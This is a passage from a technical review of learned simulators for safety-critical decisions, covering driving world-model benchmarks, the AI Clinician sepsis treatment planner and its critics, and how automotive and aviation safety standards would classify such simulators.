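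Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveOddsBench*, got around this with a method from weather forecasting. They gave a simulator two seconds of real video and had it generate 16 futures. They then measured the same quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead after four seconds, in all 16 and in the real recording. If the simulator has the odds right, nothing distinguishes the real outcome from the generated ones, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the 17. It should therefore be the smallest or largest in 2 of 17 cases, or 11.8%. This holds whatever the true odds in each situation, so they could pool the results of 200 recordings.

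They tested 11 models this way and fixed their hypotheses and analysis before measuring any of the test videos. They also ran each real recording through the model's own video compression, so that real and generated videos would carry the same visual flaws. The real outcome fell outside all 16 generated futures in 28% to 61% of cases, depending on the model. In one recording, the car ahead braked, but it didn't brake in any of the futures generated by Orbis 2, the model with the best overall result.

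That single case proves little, and the researchers say they chose it to show the failure. If drivers brake in 2% of such situations, a set of 16 futures generated with exactly the right odds would contain no braking 72% of the time. The pooled result is much stronger evidence, and it means the generated futures were too similar to one another, shifted to one side, or both. Two models tended to put the car ahead too far away, which would make a planner that follows too closely look better than it is, and three put it too close. The largest errors were in the simulated car's own motion. In five models its speed was already wrong at the start, which may be easier to correct than errors in another driver's behaviour.

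Still, nine of the 11 models predicted better than a baseline that ignores the video and draws from typical outcomes, and Orbis 2's error was 56% lower than the baseline's. Larger models weren't consistently better. Orbis 2, with a billion parameters, did slightly better than a model with 16 billion, and a model with 22 billion missed the real outcome in half of all cases. Models made for driving ranked first and in the last three places, so the advantage in realistic motion that Zhou and colleagues found for them doesn't seem to extend to predicting how likely each outcome is.

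*DriveOddsBench* tests how a simulator continues a scene from a recorded history, not how the scene would respond to an action the planner imposes. A simulator could pass it and still mispredict how other drivers react to a merge, as could any model that learns from logs. Failing is more informative, because a developer has little reason to trust a model's predictions of how drivers would react to something new if it misjudges how often they brake in ordinary traffic.

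### Scores that predict other scores

Closed-loop tests are slow and need a simulator that reacts to the planner, so developers want an open-loop score that predicts the closed-loop result. Older open-loop scores don't predict it well. *NAVSIM* (2024) notes that they favoured learned planners, while planners with hand-written rules did well in closed-loop tests.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for planners with both open-loop and closed-loop scores. The open-loop test was the first version of NAVSIM, in which a planner proposes a four-second path through a recorded scene. Its score is the product of a mark for avoiding collisions, a mark for staying on the drivable area, and a weighted average of marks for progress, time to collision and comfort. The closed-loop test was Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes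 in CARLA. Its score is the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction, for example by 40% for hitting a vehicle.

The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven planners between the closed-loop score and the simplest open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and the human's. A perfect measure of error would give −1. But the seven pairs of figures in the paper give −0.14, which makes the measure look even less useful. The NAVSIM scores tracked the closed-loop score much more closely across eight planners.

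| NAVSIM score | Rank correlation with the closed-loop score |
|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.90 |
| Progress along the route | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.45 |

The correlation of 0.90 is high, but it comes largely from separating weak planners from strong ones, so the NAVSIM score would be least useful to a developer who has to choose among good planners. The three planners with the best NAVSIM scores, 93.5, 92.0 and 91.6, scored 83.0, 89.2 and 66.8 in the closed-loop test. The third, SafeDrive, had the best open-loop marks of all eight planners for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but came fifth in the closed-loop test.

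Wang, Jiang and colleagues blame SafeDrive's fall mainly on penalties for driving too slowly. This is doubtful, because they also say that the scoring rules behind these closed-loop figures report slow driving separately. Their other explanation fits better. In NAVSIM, other vehicles follow their recorded tracks, so a planner that always keeps its distance scores well. In a closed-loop test, the same planner may wait indefinitely for a gap.

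Eight planners are also a small sample. A single planner's closed-loop score can vary by about 5 points between runs, and two pairs of neighbours in the ranking differ by less than that. The planners also differ in their sensors, training data and design. The link between open-loop and closed-loop results may be more regular within one family of designs. Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite a Waymo study in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together predictably as the developers added data and computing power. Open-loop scores may therefore be more useful for tracking one planner's progress than for choosing between planners.

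Cao and colleagues tried to get closer to a closed-loop result without running one. Their method, *pseudo-simulation*, is the basis of the second version of NAVSIM, with its views rendered in advance. It has two stages:

1. The planner sees a real image and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulation, in which other cars react by following the Intelligent Driver Model, scores the path and records where the car ends up.
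2. The planner then sees images rendered from various positions around the place where the human driver ended up, and proposes a path from each. The positions lie up to two metres to either side. The method scores these paths too, and gives most weight to the positions closest to where the planner's own first path ended.

The final result is the product of the two stages' scores. A planner that drifts half a metre to the left in the first stage therefore has to show mainly that it can recover from that drift.

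Cao and colleagues checked the method against eight-second closed-loop tests of 83 planners in nuPlan, an established driving simulator. The correlation was 0.89, against 0.83 for the best open-loop score, and pseudo-simulation ran the planner only 13 times per scene instead of 80. The sample is ten times larger than that of Wang, Jiang and colleagues, but planners in nuPlan receive the exact positions of other road users instead of camera images. The comparison therefore supports the two-stage scoring but can't show whether the method scores camera-based planners correctly when they are given rendered images.

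Both studies also compare one simulated test with another. Cao and colleagues say they haven't shown a correlation with real driving. If the simulated drivers in a closed-loop test always brake for a merging car, the test will pass some unsafe planners, and an open-loop score that predicts its results perfectly will pass them too.

### What safe driving leaves out

Human drivers avoid most crashes, so their logs contain almost no examples of a car that keeps driving towards a barrier. If a planner keeps going, the simulator has to extrapolate, and it may slow the car down despite the planner's command or let it pass through the barrier.

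*HelloWorld* steers its simulated car along paths that nobody drove, including one that crosses a road barrier into the oncoming lane. The paper presents this as a test of control, and it is a reasonable one. But a real car would hit the barrier, so a simulator that follows the path exactly shows something impossible, and a test of a planner that chose this path would record no collision. *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories* (2026) addresses this conflict with a model that aims to reconcile planners' paths with physically consistent video.

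Developers can make some simulators generate crashes, as Arai and colleagues did with Terra. These scenes can help developers find situations in which a planner fails. They are less useful for judging how bad the failure would be, because there are few crash recordings for checking the speed and angle of a simulated impact.

Training data is easier to generate for the stage before a crash, when the car is out of position but can still recover. *SimScale* (2025) moves the car in recorded scenes to positions the human driver never reached, then generates a good way to continue from each. Other vehicles react according to the Intelligent Driver Model. A planner can then learn from these recoveries as well as the original recordings.

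The public ranking for pseudo-simulation in March 2026 gave some indication of how well this works. LTF, an older camera-based planner, scored 96.2 for collision avoidance on real images but 77.7 when it started from displaced positions. SimScale's entry fell from 99.5 to 94.5, the smallest drop among the ten entries that didn't receive exact data about the road and traffic. SimScale's overall score was 53.2, compared with 25.1 for LTF and 54.5 for the best of the ten.

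The entries differ in more than their training data, so we can't tell from the ranking how much of SimScale's advantage comes from the simulated recoveries. The test also closely resembles the training, since both displace the car from a human's path and surround it with cars that obey the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule that real drivers only roughly follow. SimScale's planner may have learned to recover, or it may partly have learned to deal with this simulated traffic.

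The two comma.ai policies that Goff and colleagues trained in simulators are stronger evidence that flawed simulators can produce better drivers. The policies passed nearly all their closed-loop tests in a separate, conventional simulator and later steered real cars, so they couldn't have succeeded just by exploiting errors in the simulators they were trained in.

That supports using such simulators for training more than for testing, because a developer can train a planner in an inaccurate simulator and then check elsewhere whether it improved.

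## Clinical decisions: simulated patients and treatment plans

Developers can check a driving simulator by testing the car on a closed track, but testing a new dose means giving it to a patient. Researchers therefore learn a simulated patient from hospital records, use it to compute a treatment plan, and judge the plan mainly on other records. That judgement is difficult. The developers and critics of one sepsis system, for example, have publicly disagreed about almost every step.

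### How records become a treatment plan

The system is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). It learned from 17,083 intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital. The method is simple enough to set out in full:

1. Divide up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps, and summarise 48 measurements for each step.
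2. Group similar summaries into 750 clusters. Each cluster is a state, and two further states mark the end of a stay in survival or death.
3. Sort the fluids and vasopressors given in each step into 25 combined doses.
4. Count how often each state and dose led to each next state. These shares are the simulator's probabilities.
5. Set a reward of 100 for a patient who is alive after 90 days and −100 for one who has died, and find the dose with the highest expected reward in each state.

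For the last step, the program starts from a random plan, works out the value of every state under it, switches each state to its best dose, and repeats until no dose changes. The value of a state s is then

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + g × V(s′)]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, R is the reward for reaching one, and g is the discount factor, 0.99 here.

All of this rests on fairly few examples. The simulator was built from four-fifths of the admissions, at about 14 steps each, or roughly 200,000 steps in total. That averages about 10 examples for each combination of the 750 states and 25 doses. Komorowski and colleagues excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, but six examples are hardly more reliable than four. Suppose 15% of patients in some state die whatever dose they get. If doctors gave one dose only six times, there is a 38% chance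 that all six patients survived, in which case the simulator treats that dose as perfectly safe. If five doses are this rare, there is about a 91% chance that at least one looks perfectly safe, and the planner will pick such a dose.

A similar sepsis simulator did overestimate the value of the plan learned from it. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, which three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote, reports a simulated score of about 70, with a discount factor of 0.95. If every patient survived a stay of average length, the score would be only about 51. To reach 70, the plan would have to save every patient and cut their stays roughly in half.

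### What the preparation of the data hides

Vasopressors act almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover with the drug within a single four-hour step. The summary of that step may then show normal pressure alongside a large dose. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, warn that a simulator could learn from such summaries that vasopressors suit patients with normal pressure. In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) admit that four hours is "quite coarse" but defend it as a first compromise with the available data.

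Hospitals also measure different things at different intervals. The developers carried the last known value forward for a limited time, then filled the remaining gaps in the Boston data with values from similar patients. The simulator treats filled-in values the same as measured ones, so a patient who has just got worse can appear stable. The database dates lab results from when staff took the sample, so the system could use some results before any doctor had seen them.

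The treatment plan can change substantially with how patient records are grouped into states. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* grouped the same records into 100 clusters five times, changing only the random starting point. The plans from the last four runs agreed with the first on 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the first plan fell to 14%. At least some of these plans must recommend the wrong dose for many patients, and the method gives doctors no way to identify which ones.

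Errors also arise when a planner's list of treatments is incomplete. In the same paper, researchers trained a planner whose only choice was whether to put a patient on a breathing tube, and it recommended the tube noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but the tube was the only treatment it could recommend. The overuse disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors as options. The AI Clinician has a similar gap. It can add fluid or stop adding it, but it cannot recommend diuretics, which remove excess fluid. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a 2026 case study of sepsis decisions, counts diuretics among the three main treatments it considers.

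The two sides' most reasonable disagreement is about the reward. Jeter and colleagues want to reward the system for keeping blood pressure in a healthy range, because a planner rewarded only for survival after 90 days may never learn what the drugs are for. Komorowski and colleagues answer that treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels in trials have sometimes worsened survival. Both are right, so the developer must choose between a frequent reward that may favor the wrong treatment and a correct one that comes only once per patient, after a dozen or more decisions.

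### The evidence for the AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues tested their plan on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American hospitals. On the scale from −100 to 100, they estimated a median value of 84.5 for the plan and 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. Because discounting can only shrink a positive score, 84.5 implies that at most about 8% of patients would die, while 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. By this estimate, the plan would have halved mortality just by adjusting two treatments that all these hospitals already used. That is possible, but the researchers note in their 2018 paper that new sepsis treatments had uniformly failed for 10 to 15 years.

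The estimate comes from reweighting the records so that the very few patients whose doctors happened to follow the plan stand in for everyone. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* applied this kind of estimate to a comparable plan and found that, on average, only 25 of 3,855 test patients had received the recommended treatment throughout. These patients were also unusual, staying for 3.7 steps on average, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a plan that always chose the doctors' most common dose matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

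For the test, the AI Clinician's developers changed their plan to give the recommended dose 99% of the time and some other dose 1% of the time. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but patients whose treatment departed from the plan still have little effect on the result. If the 1% is shared equally among 24 other doses, each departure makes a patient's treatment about 2,400 times less likely under the plan, and the patient's weight shrinks accordingly.

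Jeter and colleagues noticed that, by the same kind of estimate, giving no drugs to anyone usually scored better than the doctors' treatment. Komorowski and colleagues reply that this estimate uses only patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They add that their own plan can't be benefiting from the same bias, since it gives more vasopressors than doctors do. Their explanation of the no-drug result is correct, but it supports the critics' main point, which is that the method scores each plan on a different group of patients. A plan can gain from this without resembling the no-drug plan. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how a plan that withholds treatment only from critically ill patients would score well. Doctors almost never do this, so most of the patients who died would drop out of the estimate.

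The critics' own experiment is weaker. They wrote a version of the system that used one-hour steps and included only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. For one patient, it recommended neither treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues object that the critics hand-picked this one patient, that the recommendations came from a different model, and that the patient's doctors had also tolerated very low pressure for more than 10 hours. The example shows that the general method can produce such advice, but not that the AI Clinician does.

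The developers offer two further checks. In the first, they ran 2.5 million simulated patients under the doctors' own treatment choices. The simulator predicted that 22.47% would die, and the death rate among real patients was 22.5%. A simulator built by counting reproduces the recorded flow of patients through its states whenever it copies the doctors' choices, so the two figures should match almost automatically if they come from the same patients. The check doesn't test what would happen under other choices, which the plan depends on.

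In the second, from the original paper, patients whose doses came closest to the recommendations had the lowest mortality. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* drew the same kind of graph for its own plan, for random doses and for no treatment, and found the same pattern each time. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Most recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the graph, so the patients with a large gap between actual and recommended dose were mostly those given large doses, and sicker patients get larger doses.

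The evidence can't support the survival benefit claimed for the AI Clinician, because a harmful treatment plan could have produced much of the same evidence. This doesn't prove that the system's advice is bad. Komorowski and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and say the system is "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment.

### Reading the simulated patients' charts

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code. They picked cases where its advice looked surprising or its predicted outcomes looked surprisingly good, and compared the simulated patients with the real patients' notes.

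One patient was a woman recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Doctors most often gave patients in her state 30 millilitres of fluid and no vasopressors. The plan called for 848 millilitres and a substantial vasopressor dose, which doctors had chosen in only 6 of the 632 times the state occurred. Her real doctors were giving her diuretics to remove fluid at the time. In two of five simulated futures, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors, although real patients first have to come off the drug and be monitored. Her simulated blood pressure also barely responded to the vasopressors.

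The patient may not have belonged in the data, because the system identified sepsis partly from antibiotics and lab cultures, and surgical patients routinely get antibiotics as a precaution. A later study of the AI Clinician excludes planned surgical admissions for this reason, according to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah.

The second patient died of respiratory failure, probably from a combination of lung disease, pneumonia and a lung cancer discovered during the stay. All the simulated futures from the same starting state ended in survival. The state consisted of vital signs, lab results, treatments and similar data, and two patients can look alike on all of these even if only one has a tumour. Some facts are also hidden from a car's planner, such as another driver's intentions, but these usually become clear within seconds.

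Ji and colleagues chose these cases because they looked wrong, so the cases can't show how often such errors occur. In 15 of the rebuilt system's 750 states, doctors chose the recommended dose at most 1% of the time. Komorowski and colleagues had written that their system doesn't suggest decisions that doctors almost never took, and reported that in 513 states more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended dose. The two findings are compatible for most states, but the bypass patient shows that the safeguard can fail.

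### Refuting a simulated patient

Because of possible confounding, researchers can't use records to certify that a simulator predicts the effects of treatment correctly, but they can sometimes use them to show that it is wrong. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for such errors in digital twins, which are simulations of particular real systems, here patients' bodies.

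In the hospital example from earlier, the records alone showed that giving the drug to everyone would have killed between 16.5% and 66.5% of patients. A simulator that predicts 12% must therefore be wrong. The true figure is 22.5%, but the records can't rule out a simulator that predicts 33% or 60%.

For a treatment plan with several steps, the test works like this:

1. Choose a plan, a measurement and a group of patients, such as glucose after three hours in patients whose blood pressure started low.
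2. For each real patient who received the whole plan, use the recorded value.
3. For each patient whose treatment departed from it, assume the lowest plausible value, then repeat with the highest.
4. Reject the simulator if its average falls outside the resulting range by more than chance would explain.

The width of the range, as a fraction of the widest possible range, equals the fraction of patients who departed from the plan. Cornish and colleagues narrow the range by also grouping patients by what happened to them during treatment. Doctors tend to treat similar patients alike, so more of the patients in a group defined in this detail may have received the same sequence of treatments.

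They applied the test to Pulse, an open-source simulator of human physiology, using the first four hours of care for 11,677 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. Pulse consists of hand-written equations, but the test examines only a simulator's output, so it would work equally well on a learned one. They chose hypotheses using 5% of the patients and tested them on the rest, for a total of 1,442 hypotheses about 14 measurements. They set the threshold for rejection so that the chance of even one false rejection was at most 5%.

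Pulse failed at least one test on 10 of the 14 measurements. These are some of them, alongside results from an older, simpler version of the bounds that ignores what happened along the way.

| Measurement | Rejected, new bounds | Rejected, older bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride in the blood | 24 of 94 | 1 of 46 |
| Sodium in the blood | 21 of 94 | 9 of 46 |
| Potassium in the blood | 13 of 94 | 0 of 46 |
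| Skin temperature | 10 of 86 | 9 of 46 |
| Glucose in the blood | 5 of 96 | 1 of 46 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 2 of 154 | 0 of 46 |

Pulse consistently put chloride and skin temperature too low, and sodium and glucose too high. A developer can use this pattern to find the faulty part of the simulator, and a user can stop relying on those outputs. The two rejections for systolic blood pressure show that Pulse also gets systolic blood pressure wrong in some cases. In the other 152 systolic blood pressure tests, Pulse may have been accurate, or too few patients may have received the same treatment for the records to reveal an error.

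Comparing a simulator directly with the records can give the opposite answer from the test. In one pair of cases involving bicarbonate, Pulse was closer to the recorded averages in the case where the test proved it wrong than in the case where it might have been right.

The test assumes that future patients resemble the recorded ones, but the MIMIC-III records date from 2001 to 2012. It would also provide much less evidence about two days of treatment than about four hours, because few patients follow a long plan to the end.

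### Forecasts and treatment effects

Newer simulators such as EHRWorld generate whole patient histories. They can be used to forecast how a patient will fare under the care doctors usually give or to predict what a different treatment would do, two tasks that are easy to confuse.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes an early study by Celi and colleagues that used the first 24 hours of data on 3,014 patients to predict their fluid needs on the second day. The best model was 77.8% accurate. However, patient records contain the amount of fluid given, which may differ from the amount needed, so a forecast of treatment can be mistaken for a forecast of need. If doctors habitually gave too much fluid, following even a perfect forecast would mean giving too much.

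Generated histories have the same problem. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients whose kidneys are starting to fail, a good forecaster will generate worse kidney results after the drug, and a planner will treat the drug as harmful to kidneys. In EHRWorld, a drug's effect appears only in later test results, so a user can't inspect the supposed effect separately from the forecast. Accuracy on unseen histories is therefore good evidence for using such a model to anticipate a patient's decline, but weak evidence for using it to choose a drug.

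Testing on a second hospital's records doesn't solve this. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) learned a steroid-dosing plan from one database and validated it on another. The AI Clinician's test covered 128 hospitals. Such tests can reveal that a plan relied on one hospital's quirks. But if doctors in both places give the strongest treatment to the sickest patients, both sets of records contain the same misleading pattern, and a plan that relies on it still passes.

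### Tests in real hospitals

The AI Clinician has since gone to British hospitals in two stages. The first was a passive evaluation under Imperial College London's 2022 protocol, *AI Clinician XP1*. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run the system in "shadow mode" in two hospital groups, hiding its recommendations from the doctors on duty. Off-duty doctors reviewed them instead.

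This can catch alarming advice on current patients and show whether the software handles live data. But it is still an open-loop test, because the patient receives the doctor's dose regardless of what the system recommends.

Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the second stage, in which the system runs in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. The Health Research Authority says the aim is to find out whether doctors accept the tool and whether it works technically, to prepare for later trials. The registry lists the study as observational. The study doesn't assign patients to care with or without the advice, so it isn't designed to show whether the advice saves lives.

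The field has moved slowly. In June 2026, the review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* still called for prospective evaluation before hospitals deploy such systems, and the steroid plan published that August was based entirely on past records. Caution is reasonable because following a learned treatment plan could harm patients. Lu, Shahn and colleagues make this point in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, contrasting such plans with game-playing programs, which researchers can evaluate by letting them play.

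### Whether a doctor would stop a bad recommendation

In medicine, the system only advises, and a doctor who disagrees can ignore it. A driverless car lacks this protection, and a safety driver has far less time to decide than a doctor. How much this protects patients depends on whether doctors can tell bad advice from good.

Any doctor at the bypass patient's bedside would see that she was recovering and would question giving her nearly a litre of fluid. A moderately wrong recommendation for a very sick patient is harder to catch. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that doctors still debate the right balance of fluids and vasopressors. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such recommendations, calls the influence of treatment on individual sepsis patients "largely unknowable". If that is right, a doctor has little to check the advice against.

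Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are harmful. A doctor who can't tell them apart and follows 60% of all advice will act on 6 harmful recommendations and 54 good ones. Patients suffer less harm only because the doctor uses the system less. A doctor who spots the 5 most obvious errors and follows everything else will act on 5 harmful recommendations and 90 good ones. This is much better, but the doctor still follows the half of the harmful recommendations that look reasonable.

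The AI Clinician's developers tried to restrict it to doses that doctors commonly give. This kind of restriction removes many of the obvious errors, but those that remain look like ordinary practice, so a doctor is less likely to notice them. A doctor could guard against them by rejecting any advice that differs from his or her own plan, but then the system would have no effect. For example, the AI Clinician would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time. If the AI Clinician is right to recommend them more often, the benefit comes from the recommendations that a sceptical doctor would refuse.

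Doctors can't easily learn from experience which treatment recommendations to distrust, whereas a safety driver who wrongly trusts the car usually finds out immediately. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, so one more death after a bad recommendation doesn't stand out.

Researchers have begun to study how doctors use this advice, but most of this work doesn't test whether doctors catch its errors. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios, some chosen because both of the AI Clinician's doses resembled those the real doctors had given and others because only one did. This design can measure how far a suggestion moves a prescription, but not whether the new dose is better, because a dose that matches past practice isn't necessarily correct. Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues, in *Exploring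 the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, interviewed nine clinicians and nurses in London. Their interviews are useful for designing the tool, but nine people are far too few to estimate how often users would miss an error.

A developer who wants to count the doctor as a safeguard would need a different experiment. The developer would mix recommendations that experts agree are dangerous into realistic cases, without telling the participants which they are, and compare how often doctors refuse the dangerous advice and the sound advice. This would cover only errors that experts can recognise. If a confounded simulator favours a plausible dose that kills slightly more patients, no individual doctor could see the difference, and only a randomised trial would reveal it.

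## What safety-critical engineering asks of models and tools

Standards for cars and aircraft treat software that runs in the product differently from tools for developing or testing it. A learned simulator can be either. If a car uses one to decide whether to merge, it is product software. If developers use it only to test the planner, it is a tool, and its errors can cause them to miss a fault in the planner. A simulator used to train the planner is also a tool, but its errors affect the planner's behavior, as flawed training data would.

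The evidence a developer needs depends on what the simulator is used for as well as how accurate it is. The main standards were not written for learned simulators, so applying them takes some interpretation.

### Confidence in automotive tools

ISO 26262 is the main standard for protecting people from malfunctioning electronics and software in road vehicles. It gives safety requirements a level from A to D, with D the strictest, and the car's software has to meet the requirements at its level. The standard rates tools separately, and itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)* explains that these include modelling, test and analysis tools as well as the compilers that produce the car's code.

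The rating combines two judgements, which Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* sets out. *Tool impact* is TI1 if the developer can argue that a malfunction of the tool could neither introduce an error into the product nor leave one undetected. Otherwise it is TI2. *Tool error detection* is TD1 if the developer has high confidence that other measures will prevent or catch the tool's errors, TD2 for medium confidence, and TD3 in all other cases. Together they give the *tool confidence level*, or TCL:

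| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

According to Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?*, a tool rated TCL1, the best result, needs no formal qualification, but one rated TCL2 or TCL3 does. To qualify a tool, a developer can point to its record in earlier projects, assess how its makers developed it, test it, or show that its makers built it to a safety standard. For a TCL3 tool used on level D software, ISO 26262 favours the last two methods.

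The rating applies to a particular use of the tool and depends heavily on the developer's other checks. Suppose developers test a planner in a simulator, then repeat 200 of the merges on a test track with human drivers. If the simulator gets 1 merge in 20 wrong, the track tests will include about ten of those merges, so TD1 may be reasonable. If it gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, the track tests have only an 18% chance of including even one, and the developers should choose TD3. The simulator therefore needs the most evidence for tests that nobody can repeat in reality, such as near-collisions, which are also the tests developers most want a simulator for.

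### Qualification of aviation tools

Aircraft software follows DO-178C, with a companion document, DO-330, for tools. DO-178C assigns software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D, where its effects would be minor. It also has three criteria for what a tool's error could do. The criterion and the software level together determine the *tool qualification level*, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* gives the full set:

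| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: insert an error, because its output is part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: miss an error, when developers also use its result to justify cutting other processes | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

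The same test tool can fall under criterion 2 or criterion 3, depending on how developers use it. A simulator falls under criterion 3 if it adds 10,000 runs to an unchanged test programme, but under criterion 2 if the developers drop half of their flight tests because it found no problems.

A tool needs qualification only if the developer relies on its output without verifying it, as Rapita Systems notes. DO-330, the aviation standard for tool qualification, started from DO-178, according to AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215*, so a tool at the strictest level, TQL-1, needs roughly the same care as flight software. At TQL-5, the least strict level, the user mainly has to show that the tool does what the project needs.

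### One simulator in three uses

Suppose a company uses one world model for live planning, training and testing, and a wrong merge falls under automotive level D. The third column shows how an aircraft developer might classify the same model for level A software under DO-178C, which doesn't apply to cars.

| Use | ISO 26262 | DO-178C and DO-330 | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
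| Live planning | Product software, level D | Product software, level A | The predictions are good enough for the decisions, or something else prevents harm when they aren't |
| Training | TI2, with a TCL that depends on later tests | Closest to criterion 1, TQL-1 | Independent tests would reveal anything dangerous that the policy learned |
| Testing, on top of full road tests | TI2, and TCL1 if the road tests would reveal its errors | Criterion 3, TQL-5 | The simulator reports the failures it is meant to find |
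| Testing, in place of some road tests | TI2, and probably TCL3 | Criterion 2, TQL-4 | The same, including for situations that nobody tests on the road |

Training a policy is the hardest use of a simulator to classify. Criterion 1, read literally, covers tools whose output is part of the aircraft's software. A simulator falls outside it because its output is training examples, which a separate program turns into a policy. But the simulator can still introduce an error into the policy, and nobody can find that error by reading the neural network's weights. Classifying the simulator as TQL-1 would be impractical, however, because a developer at that level has to trace the tool's behaviour from written requirements to code, and a learned simulator gets most of its behaviour from data.

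A developer can avoid this problem by verifying the policy itself, as comma.ai did in a conventional simulator. Tests in the training simulator don't count as a measure for detecting that simulator's errors, so the tool confidence level (TCL) has to be based on other tests.

TQL-5 may be hard for a test simulator to meet, even though it sounds like an easy standard. An engineer checking a tool that measures how much of a program the tests have run can write a small program and work out the right answer by hand. A developer can't do this for a generated merge, because that would require knowing when a real merge would have ended in a crash, which is what the simulator is meant to predict.

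### Failures without a fault

A learned simulator with no failed components or coding errors can still wrongly predict that a van will brake. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so it largely doesn't cover such errors. Three later documents address them.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, meaning hazards that arise because a system isn't good enough for the situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. An analyst looks for a weakness in the system, called a functional insufficiency, and for a triggering condition that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover the unknown ones. A simulator can help them discover only events it can generate. If the logs it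 learned from contain no vehicle travelling the wrong way down a slip road, thousands of simulated merges may never include one.

ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adapts these ideas to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Under it, developers write safety requirements for a dataset, check the data against them and keep monitoring the system after release. This approach can work well for simulated training examples. For instance, a developer could require that drivers in the generated merges refuse to yield as often as real drivers do, and reject the data if they yield too often. This check is more useful than a tool rating alone because it identifies the error that would train the policy to merge dangerously.

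UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers autonomous products and requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. It lists topics the argument must address, without prescribing one test or a pass mark, and requires an independent assessment. It also calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether the argument still holds once the product is in use.

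### A simulator error in a hazard analysis and a safety case

A hazard analysis under ISO 26262 rates how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation occurs, and how likely those involved are to avoid the harm. For a driverless car that pulls into the path of a van on a motorway, an analyst could well choose the worst rating on all three, which gives level D. The simulator then appears among the causes:

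1. The simulator predicts too often that drivers will brake for a merging car. This is the functional insufficiency.
2. The car meets a van whose driver is looking at a phone. This is the triggering condition.
3. "Merge now" scores better than "wait", and the car pulls out.
4. The van hits the car unless its driver reacts or another system intervenes.

If the company used the simulator only for training, the third step changes, and the policy merges because it learned that small gaps usually open up. An error in a test simulator allows a planner that merges this way onto the road, because the simulated vans braked for it, but the error doesn't start the sequence. An analysis that lists only the causes of a crash could therefore omit the test simulator, even though a better one might have prevented the crash.

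In the safety case, the test simulator's error undermines a different part of the argument, the link between the evidence and the claim. The company claims that its car won't enter a gap that is about to close, and its evidence is 10,000 simulated merges without a collision. That evidence supports the claim only if simulated drivers react much as real ones do. The safety case has to state this as a separate claim with its own support, because running more simulated merges can't make up for simulated drivers that react unrealistically.

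Developers can test that claim after release with a performance indicator. In the earlier example of drivers' hidden signals, a developer would expect about 91 yields in 100 merges but observe about 64. This evidence would arrive only after cars had made those merges, so it can be used to correct a safety case but can't replace the work needed before release.

### How flight simulators qualify

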